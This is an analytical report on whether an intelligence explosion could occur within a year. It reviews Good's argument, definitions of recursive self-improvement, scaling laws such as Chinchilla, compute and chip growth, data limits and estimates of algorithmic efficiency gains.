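# Could scaling, multimodal input, embodied training and new reasoning methods produce an intelligence explosion within a year?

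## What the claim says and what "within a year" means

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build even better ones, until advances that would have taken years arrive in months. The idea dates from the 1960s. Proponents now often expect it to happen soon. On this view, AI will far surpass human ability within about a year through a combination of larger models (a model is the trained program inside a system such as ChatGPT), training on images and video, training in robot bodies or simulated worlds, better reasoning methods and more efficient algorithms.

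### Good's argument

The classic statement of the claim comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good also thought that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He considered it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before the twentieth century ended.

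The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good's argument needs designers to repeat the redesign over and over, a step Good left unstated. Each improvement must also leave the next one easy enough to find. Suppose the first new generation of machines takes two years to build, and each generation works twice as fast as the one before. If every redesign takes the same amount of work, the second generation takes one year, the third six months, and the endless series fits into four years. (The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published this toy model in 1985.) If each redesign instead takes three times as much work as the last, the second generation takes three years and the third four and a half, so progress slows down even though every machine is a better designer than its predecessor.

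Both cases are consistent with Good's premises. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection in economic terms, arguing that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the process has to wait for something the machines cannot supply. Industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep progress steady. AI research may turn out differently, but that has to be measured, so Good's "unquestionably" was too strong.

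### What counts as an explosion

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The threshold is not sharp, but doubling the pace, which fits two years of progress into one, does not qualify. A tenfold increase, which fits a year of progress into about five weeks, clearly does.

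Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter, mathematical sense, in which AI ability goes to infinity in a finite time. If ability grows at a rate proportional to itself, growth is exponential, so every doubling takes equally long and ability stays finite on every date. If the rate is proportional to the square of ability, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and ability passes every finite level before a fixed date.

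Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally to happen. Researchers who use such equations expect them to stop matching reality before then. Real AI systems improve in cycles: someone designs a system, trains it and uses it to help build the next one. Ord shows that ability can become infinite by a given date only if the cycles shorten towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to finish by then. If every cycle takes at least a day, that is impossible, however large the gain from each one. This is a good reason to set the strict sense aside, but it is not evidence against years of progress in months, because growth can be faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite.

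The term "recursive self-improvement" causes more confusion because writers use it in different senses. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has published a short survey of the term by two of its researchers. Some writers use it whenever AI systems contribute to making better AI systems. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for AI systems that improve themselves with no people involved. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. The first sense is the broadest and assumes the least. In that sense, recursive self-improvement is well under way, since AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

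Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term "intelligence explosion" and ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as chips or human researchers. This differs from an explosion because self-sustaining acceleration can be slow. If it added one per cent to the pace each year, it would take generations to become dramatic. Progress could also become many times faster without self-sustaining acceleration, if replacing human researchers with AI raised the pace in a single jump and it then stayed constant.

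### Software, chips and factories

How fast an explosion could go depends on what has to improve. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes an explosion that runs on better software alone, one that also needs AI to design better chips, and one that needs AI and robots to take over the whole industrial chain, from mining to chip factories.

They compare the three by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a developer needs half as many calculations to reach the same level of ability. A developer who uses four times as many calculations, with methods that need a third as many for the same result, raises effective compute twelvefold. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026),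 written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, applies the same multiplication to the industry's whole stock of chips. Each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power, spending grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to tenfold growth a year.

| Type of explosion | What AI takes over | Main delays in the loop | Odds that progress accelerates | Room to grow in effective compute |
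|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | Training a new model: about 3 months | about 50% | about 10¹² times |
| Software and chip technology | Also chip research and design | Also fitting new technology into factories and printing chips: many months | about 75% | about 10¹⁸ times |
| Full industrial chain | Also the labour of building and running chip factories | Also building new factories: years | about 90% | about 10²³ times |

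Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough. The odds apply only once AI has taken over the work in question, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. In these estimates, the routes most likely to accelerate are also the slowest to start. A large software explosion might be complete within months. An explosion that needs the full industrial chain might start at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and become extremely fast only as the delays shorten.

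Davidson and colleagues suggest a theoretical ceiling at which effective compute might one day double every day or so, about a hundred times the recent pace. They consider it very unlikely that AI will go from human level to superintelligence in hours or days, a scenario the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed in 2014. Their reasons are that computing power is limited and training takes months. Building a new factory takes years and producing a new stock of chips takes many months, so a claim with a one-year deadline is almost entirely about software. Chips still matter, since companies will keep buying them as usual, but AI-designed chips and robot-built factories would arrive too late to drive the process.

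### Two meanings of one deadline

"Within a year" can mean that the explosion begins in the next twelve months, by about the end of 2027. It can also mean that the explosion takes less than twelve months once it begins, whether that is in 2027 or 2045.

Suppose Ana expects AI to take over AI research next summer, after which the pace of progress rises by ten per cent a year and doubles after about seven years. Ben expects the takeover in 2045, with a tenfold rise in pace within four months. A report that AI now does most of the research at a leading company supports Ana's early date, but doesn't show how quickly progress will accelerate. Ben's high speed gets support from a study showing that doubling research effort far more than doubles the improvement, though the study doesn't indicate when the takeover will happen. Someone who believes in both the early date and the high speed needs both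 findings.

On the date, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reports that in March 2026 AI did 1% of its research and development work with people supervising only in broad outline, and that this had risen to 26% by August. On the duration, Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if research effort kept producing progress as well as it has in the past and no other bottleneck emerged.

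Even that calculation, which is favourable to an explosion, does not produce one within a strict twelve-month limit. If the pace climbs along the smooth curve that such models usually assume, the first year after full automation would bring roughly a year and a half of progress at today's rate, and the next six months would bring more than two years' worth. For an explosion to begin and finish before the end of 2027, full automation would have to arrive almost immediately, and the loop would then have to run faster than this central estimate.

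### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the case for an explosion within a year has four steps, each open to a different kind of evidence.

1. Each ingredient adds ability. Trends in computing power and efficiency bear on this, and so do comparisons between models trained with and without images, video or robot data.
2. The gains combine into something much larger than any one of them. The record of overall progress is the best check here. Most of the ingredients were already at work in recent years, so the measured trend already includes their effects, and anyone who adds them on top of it counts them twice.
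3. The resulting system can do AI research: it can propose ideas, choose experiments and judge the results. Tests on research tasks bear on this, as do companies' own records of who does the work.
4. The loop then runs away. The evidence consists of estimates of how much improvement a given research effort buys, and of what else research needs besides effort.

Computing power is the most obvious of those other needs, and the loop uses it in three ways. Running the AI researchers takes inference compute, the computing power a trained model uses when it works, including for any extra reasoning. Testing their ideas takes experiment compute, and training the improved model takes training compute. A software explosion, strictly defined, happens on a fixed stock of chips, so a company that runs more AI researchers has fewer chips left for their experiments.

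The ingredients do not all matter equally to the loop. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the economy, and only the narrow ability feeds back into AI research. A system that has never moved a robot arm could still find a more efficient way to train its successor, so a failure of embodied training (training on data from acting in a physical or simulated world) would not by itself stop an explosion. The distinction also counts against the claim, because a loop that relies on problems with quickly checkable answers could improve AI rapidly in programming and mathematics but leave it much less impressive elsewhere. "Far past human ability" would then be true only of some abilities.

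### How to measure ability

Any statement about the pace of progress needs a scale. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. A single benchmark is useful for only a short time, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%, and scores in either range don't distinguish one model from another. The index links old and new benchmarks through models tested on both.

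Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows its formula from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. As a model's ability goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A program estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone. Epoch AI then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

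The two fixed points on the ECI scale are a convention, so a ten-point gain does not correspond to any particular percentage increase in intelligence. The index does not measure skills that no benchmark tests, and its single number hides uneven progress, such as a large gain in mathematics with no improvement in handling images. It still suits the question of an explosion better than any single test, because it can follow models over many years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using the method to detect sudden accelerations. The proposed test looks for one clean break in the trend, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

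METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time people need to complete a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. For each system, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time people needed, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. For GPT-5 that was about 2 hours 17 minutes. AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people, so the figure does not mean that GPT-5 works for two hours unattended. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so 50% is not its chance of success on every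 task.

The estimates are imprecise. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 in January 2026, but by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The measure is therefore least reliable for the newest models, and a near-term explosion would depend on those models.

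The tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic marking. Horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires reading and operating a computer screen, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR's tasks don't involve colleagues or changing aims, as most month-long human projects do.

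The most serious gap for the research loop is that a longer horizon does not translate directly into faster research. A system with twice the horizon may need half as many human interventions, but each one can take longer because the failures are more complicated. METR explains that working out the gain in speed would require recording how long researchers spend writing instructions, waiting, checking output and coding by hand when they work with AI on tasks of different lengths.

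## Larger models: how much one more year of computing power can add

Computing power has the longest record of any ingredient in the claim, and researchers can predict part of its effect before anyone pays for it. They use scaling laws, equations that relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of text it learns from. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that a company fits the equation to many small, cheap training runs and then forecasts the result of a much larger one.

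Performance here is measured by loss. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next.

### What ten times more compute buys

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the best-known formula:

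loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict text with certainty. The term with N is the added loss from a model being too small to represent every pattern in language, and the term with D is the added loss from training on a limited amount of text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the constants from the original training runs and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

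Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens calculations, or about 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. The formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974. With ten times the compute, split evenly between size and text, both grow 3.16-fold, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The loss falls to 1.817 + 0.055 + 0.049 = 1.921.

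The tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than 3% and raises the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token from 13.9% to 14.6%. But no model can remove most of the loss, and the tenfold increase removes a third of the rest. Another tenfold increase would remove a third of what then remains and bring the loss to 1.886, which is a smaller drop for ten times as much computing power.

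The example applies the formula well beyond the training runs it was fitted to, which used at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. The formula's constants would be different for models with newer designs and different data.

### Kaplan, Chinchilla and after

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) published the first scaling laws for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss follows a power law in model size, data and compute, which means that each tenfold increase in one of these reduces loss by the same proportion. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. They advised using most new compute to make models larger, so that a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice and trained GPT-3 and most of its rivals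 on about 300 billion tokens each.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how strongly a model's parameters are adjusted over the course of training. Kaplan's team had used one schedule length for every run, which made training on less text look worse than it was. Hoffmann's team then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an older model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

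One of the three methods in the Chinchilla paper implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the fitting program had stopped too early, and their corrected fit is consistent with 20.

Few developers now follow the recipe strictly, because it minimises only the cost of training. A company with many users also pays to run the model, so a smaller one trained for longer can be cheaper overall, as *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes in its review of later work. Researchers have also extended the scaling laws to cover the mix of training data. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that usually predicts larger runs more accurately than Chinchilla's. None of these changes removes the diminishing returns. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, says that doubling a model's size or its data lowers loss by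 only a few per cent.

### From lower loss to useful ability

A small fall in loss can matter because the last improvements in prediction come from the hard cases. Any model can learn that "the" often follows "of", but predicting the next line of a proof requires something closer to following its reasoning.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) tested the link between compute and capability using METR's time horizon. It compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in compute but hardly at all in method. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, the time horizon followed an approximate power law, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained all its Llama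 models on the same text regardless of size. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 95%. The evidence is thin because it covers only two families and many of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

The same paper allows a rough estimate of what compute adds by itself. Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Compute grew at nearly the same rate, and algorithmic efficiency, by the paper's estimate, grew about 3.5-fold a year. Effective compute, the product of the two, therefore grew between eleven- and twelvefold a year, and the horizon grew roughly as its square root. On that rule, five times the compute with unchanged methods would lengthen the horizon about 2.2 times. A model that succeeds at half of two-hour tasks would then succeed at half of tasks lasting nearly four and a half hours, which is valuable but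 a long way from an intelligence explosion.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

Averages like these can hide abrupt changes on particular tasks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a simple way this can happen. Suppose a model's underlying skill rises steadily with the logarithm of its scale, but a benchmark gives credit only when the skill passes a threshold. The score stays at zero and then jumps, even though the skill improved gradually. Problems with many steps have a similar effect. If a problem takes ten steps and one error spoils the answer, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves about 3% of problems. At 90% per step it solves about 35%, and at 99% about 90%.

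In 2022 Wei and colleagues reported many tasks on which small models failed and larger ones suddenly did well, and called these "emergent abilities". Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how the tasks were scored. When they plotted the results on continuous measures, most of the curves became smooth.

By contrast, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output changed abruptly at the same point in training, which a pass mark cannot explain. A review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that marking explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal workings. Much of this evidence concerns changes during a single model's training,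 so it gives little reason to expect the next, larger model to improve suddenly across all tasks.

A jump that comes only from the pass mark could still matter for the research loop, because real projects have pass marks too. In a project of 100 steps with no chance to correct mistakes, a system that is 95% reliable at each step finishes less than 1% of the time, while one that is 99% reliable finishes 37% of the time. Steady growth in compute could therefore make AI useful for long research projects quite suddenly. A loop might then start earlier, but that wouldn't show that the underlying progress had sped up.

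### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI tracks several quantities that people often treat as the same. The data on training runs and chip sales come from its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, and the rest come from its other databases.

| Quantity | Recent growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute in the largest language-model training runs, since 2020 | 5 times |
| Total computing power of the world's AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3 times |
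| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Computing power of the largest single data centre, since August 2024 | about 3.3 times |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times |

The growth figure of 3.3 for the total stock includes a surge in 2023, when quarterly additions were growing about sixfold a year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will gradually fall towards that rate. It may already be close, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a recent year.

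Training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips, partly because the leading companies have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips (the usual unit for comparing AI chips) at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic together probably still used only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute. If their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, their share would take about two and a half years to double. They can therefore keep growing faster than the world's total for the next twelve months.

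Longer training runs have also contributed to growth, but this source may run out sooner. Training time for leading models has grown about 1.4-fold a year, which accounts for roughly a third of past scaling. Epoch AI estimates that a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and methods than to train for longer than about nine months. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that limit around May 2027, though the estimate ranges from 2025 to 2029. Without longer runs, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless companies made up the difference with more chips.

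According to the Chinchilla formula, increasing computing power fivefold from the level used to train Chinchilla would remove about a quarter of the reducible loss, and increasing it 3.6-fold would remove about a fifth. So even a slowdown from fivefold to 3.6-fold growth would not change the next year's gain very much.

Whether the fivefold trend still holds is less certain, because companies have published little about their largest models since early 2025. The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, some 850 times Chinchilla's total. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, is large enough for a much bigger run. If each H100-equivalent does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, three months on the whole site would provide nearly ten times the compute used for Grok 4.

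### The slowdown expected after 2027

Whitfill and colleagues also model how slower growth in compute would affect the time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. Slower growth in compute therefore holds back both training runs and the discovery of better methods. Given the steady trends since 2019, the model implies that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate would also halve the horizon's.

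They then use OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. With those forecasts, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

These projections are not evidence against an explosion in 2027, because the slowdown begins after the deadline. The model also assumes that compute, never the supply of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. The authors acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software explosion, so the paper forecasts what happens without one. The projections matter to the one-year claim because the fast growth in compute that has supported progress so far may not continue long enough for a second or third attempt.

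### Chips, power and money

An AI chip needs a processor made on an advanced production line, high-bandwidth memory, and packaging that joins the two. A shortage of any one limits how many chips can ship, so total shipments reflect all three limits. Shipments are still rising fast. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom delivered, which are AI chips designed by Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

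Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an estimate that demand for the tokens models produce is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, and the price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026. The immediate danger to larger training runs is therefore competition for chips from paying customers. A company that uses half a year's new chips for a training run gives up revenue that would help pay for the next run.

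Power and buildings set a firmer limit, because a data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. Any site of that size that will be running by December 2027 is already under construction, and plans for its electricity supply are well advanced. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s, more than twice Colossus 2, but only by January 2028. A company that decided today to build far more would gain almost no extra computing power within a year, and a late grid connection could easily delay capacity it was counting on. Epoch AI guessed in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time it needs to plan and build.

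Money looks less likely to run out within twelve months. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the largest cloud companies planned to invest nearly $700 billion that year, and even this would not meet full demand. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page showed five of them on course to invest more than the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so they would need to borrow more. A case study of Anthropic that August nevertheless concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Financing gets harder later in the decade, once the leading companies already use most of the world's AI chips. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require total investment to more than double every year, from a base that is already close to 1% of world output. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

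### The stock of good text

Under the equal-growth rule, a fivefold increase in compute requires 2.2 times as much text. People don't write good text nearly that fast. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes the leading developers as moving from pretraining limited by compute to pretraining limited by data.

The simplest remedy is to reuse the same text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises earlier experiments, which found that training on the same text about four times is almost as good as using fresh text. Useful gains continue up to about sixteen passes, and gains end at around forty. A developer that had used its text only once could therefore quadruple its training tokens with almost no loss. If model size also quadrupled, that would be enough for sixteen times the compute, or about twenty months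 of growth at fivefold a year. Some developers have probably already repeated some of their text, especially those that train small models for a long time.

Another remedy is to have a model rewrite existing text. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) describes a study of more than a thousand models. The best training mixtures contained about 30% rephrased text, and training on rephrased text alone gave worse results than training on natural text. In a separate study, the benefit of synthetic mathematics stopped growing at about 300 billion tokens. Newer methods are meant to get more from each document by steering the rewriting towards what the model has not yet learned.

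*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) gives a formula that treats each reused or rewritten token as a fraction of a fresh one, so extra compute on old text counts for less than the same compute on new text. A shortage of text would therefore reduce the gain from each new chip within the year, but it is unlikely to halt pretraining.

### Whether scaling has hit a wall

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said, "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more." Over the following months many commentators argued that scaling had hit a wall. Some meant that bigger pretraining runs alone would no longer bring the usual gains, and others meant that AI progress in general was about to stall.

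The prediction of a general stall was wrong. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the score rises 28 points in two years, more than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Genewein and colleagues report that newer systems have, among other things, proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

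The narrower claim about pretraining has held up better. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that training have improved by only 6 points a year on the same index. Larger pretraining runs have kept improving models, but most of the acceleration since 2024 coincided with the introduction of reasoning training. A forecast that credits all 14 points to larger models would therefore overstate what another year of growth in computing power can add.

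## Efficiency gains: getting the same ability from less computing power

Developers can also find more efficient methods that improve a model without buying more chips. A software explosion would have to come entirely from these gains, so the one-year claim depends heavily on them.

### How to measure the gain

Researchers measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by taking the ratio of the training compute an older and a newer model needed to reach the same score. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. By 2019, a developer could match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, with 1/44 of the compute, an average gain of 1.7-fold per year over seven years.

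GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a common yardstick for language models. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a factor of about 2.55 a year (the seventh root of 700), so the requirement halves roughly every nine months. A training run that needed 700 chips in 2019 would need about 275 in 2020, 108 in 2021, and one by 2026.

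Comparisons in dollars also include savings from cheaper hardware and faster code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy can now train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, whereas the original cost about $43,000 to train. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests a rough split of this 600-fold fall: 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from faster code and 8-fold from better data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of calculations, so on these guesses algorithmic efficiency rose 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year.

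The estimated rate of efficiency gains also depends on the score chosen as the target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on an image test halved every 7.7 months. For 88% accuracy, close to the best result at the time, it halved about every three weeks.

### Estimates from 1.5 to 10 times a year

The most widely used estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which uses results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. It adds two factors to the Chinchilla formula that make each parameter and each training token worth more every year, and estimates how fast those factors grow. It finds that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is nearly a threefold gain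 each year.

Anson Ho, the paper's first author, has since written *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026), which reviews the published estimates. His best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year across the whole training process, including the stages after pretraining. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with old and new methods and extrapolated the results to larger ones.

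| Estimate | Gain per year | Part of training | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | about 3 times | Pretraining | Statistical fit to published models |
| Whitfill and colleagues | about 3.5 times | Whole process, but mostly pretraining data | Statistical fit to published models |
| Epoch AI | about 10 times (80% interval: 2 to 50) | Whole process | One researcher's judgement after a review of the evidence |
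| Gundlach and colleagues | about 1.5 times at small scale, 2.1 to 2.5 times at the largest | Pretraining | Experiments on small models, extrapolated |

Estimates of efficiency gains differ partly because they cover different things. Those limited to pretraining miss the gain from the switch to reasoning models, which by one estimate was worth as much as ten times more pretraining compute. But forecasters can't assume that a comparable gain will arrive every year.

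Sparse data also make the estimates less reliable. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Projecting that gap over a full year would give an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times. Ho excludes such results as obvious outliers, but even the estimates he keeps range from 1.1 to 300 times a year.

The statistical estimates also face selection bias. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which Anthropic has much better algorithms than xAI. Anthropic can release the leading model after training on a modest amount of data, while xAI needs a huge amount to keep up. An analyst who sees only the amounts of data and the results will conclude that extra data hardly helps, and will then credit too much of the industry's improvement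 to the passage of time, which represents better algorithms in the statistical models.

The fit in the 2024 paper does show a suspiciously weak effect of data, with an exponent of about 0.04, compared with about 0.37 in the controlled experiments behind the Chinchilla formula. If selection explained the whole gap, the estimated growth rate would be about nine times too high, and a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 13% a year. Whitfill offers this only as a first pass, because the two studies differ in many other ways. The bias could even run the other way if the companies with the best algorithms also tend to have the most data.

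Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher decides how much compute and data each model gets. For the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, researchers trained models using combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They found that improvements in recipes and data together multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives a similar figure. Contestants race to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips. METR counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. That is a 31-fold speed-up in under two years, but the contest began with a replica of a 2019 model, so contestants could draw on years of existing ideas. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by a member of Gundlach's team, therefore spreads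 the speed-up over 2019 to 2026 and gets a gain of about 1.6 times a year.

Both results are far above 13%, so selection bias probably does not explain most of the measured progress. But they come from tiny models. The largest training runs in the podcast's experiment used about 1/59,000 of Chinchilla's compute.

For pretraining at the largest scale, a gain of two to three times a year fits most of this evidence. The tenfold figure is less certain, because companies publish almost nothing about how much compute the later stages of training use. Ho also questions his own guess, because GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart but their designs are not very different. At tenfold yearly progress, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, and better data would have to account for much of that gain.

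### Where the gains come from

**Architecture and training recipes.** The largest change in basic model design since 2012 was the move from LSTMs, which process text one token at a time, to Transformers, which process many tokens in parallel. A later change, the mixture-of-experts model, uses only some of its parameters for each token and needs about half the compute of an ordinary Transformer. When Gundlach and colleagues tested other common changes one by one, most saved less than half the compute. Together these changes made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. The improvements overlap, so multiplying their separate gains will usually overestimate what a developer gets from using them all.

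Researchers still find useful changes to training methods. Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training), produced the third record in the NanoGPT speedrun, and the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. But improving a mature training recipe takes work, and METR estimates that each additional 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

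**Data quality.** Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains came from better training data rather than better algorithms. The podcast's experiment supports this at small scale. Between 2019 and 2025, newer text collections raised efficiency 12-fold and newer model recipes raised it 3.7-fold. The 2019 collection contained pages linked by Reddit users, while the 2025 collection came from a much larger sweep of the web, filtered by a program trained to recognise useful text.

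The comparison undervalues work on model design, much of which goes into making very large training runs possible. It may also overstate the value of filtering for the leading companies, because large models have more capacity to spare for bad text than small ones, and strict filtering leaves less text to learn from. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* adds that GPT-2's developers probably lost efficiency by training on the same text many times. It estimates that better text alone, with the amount of text held fixed, gives only a two- to fourfold gain.

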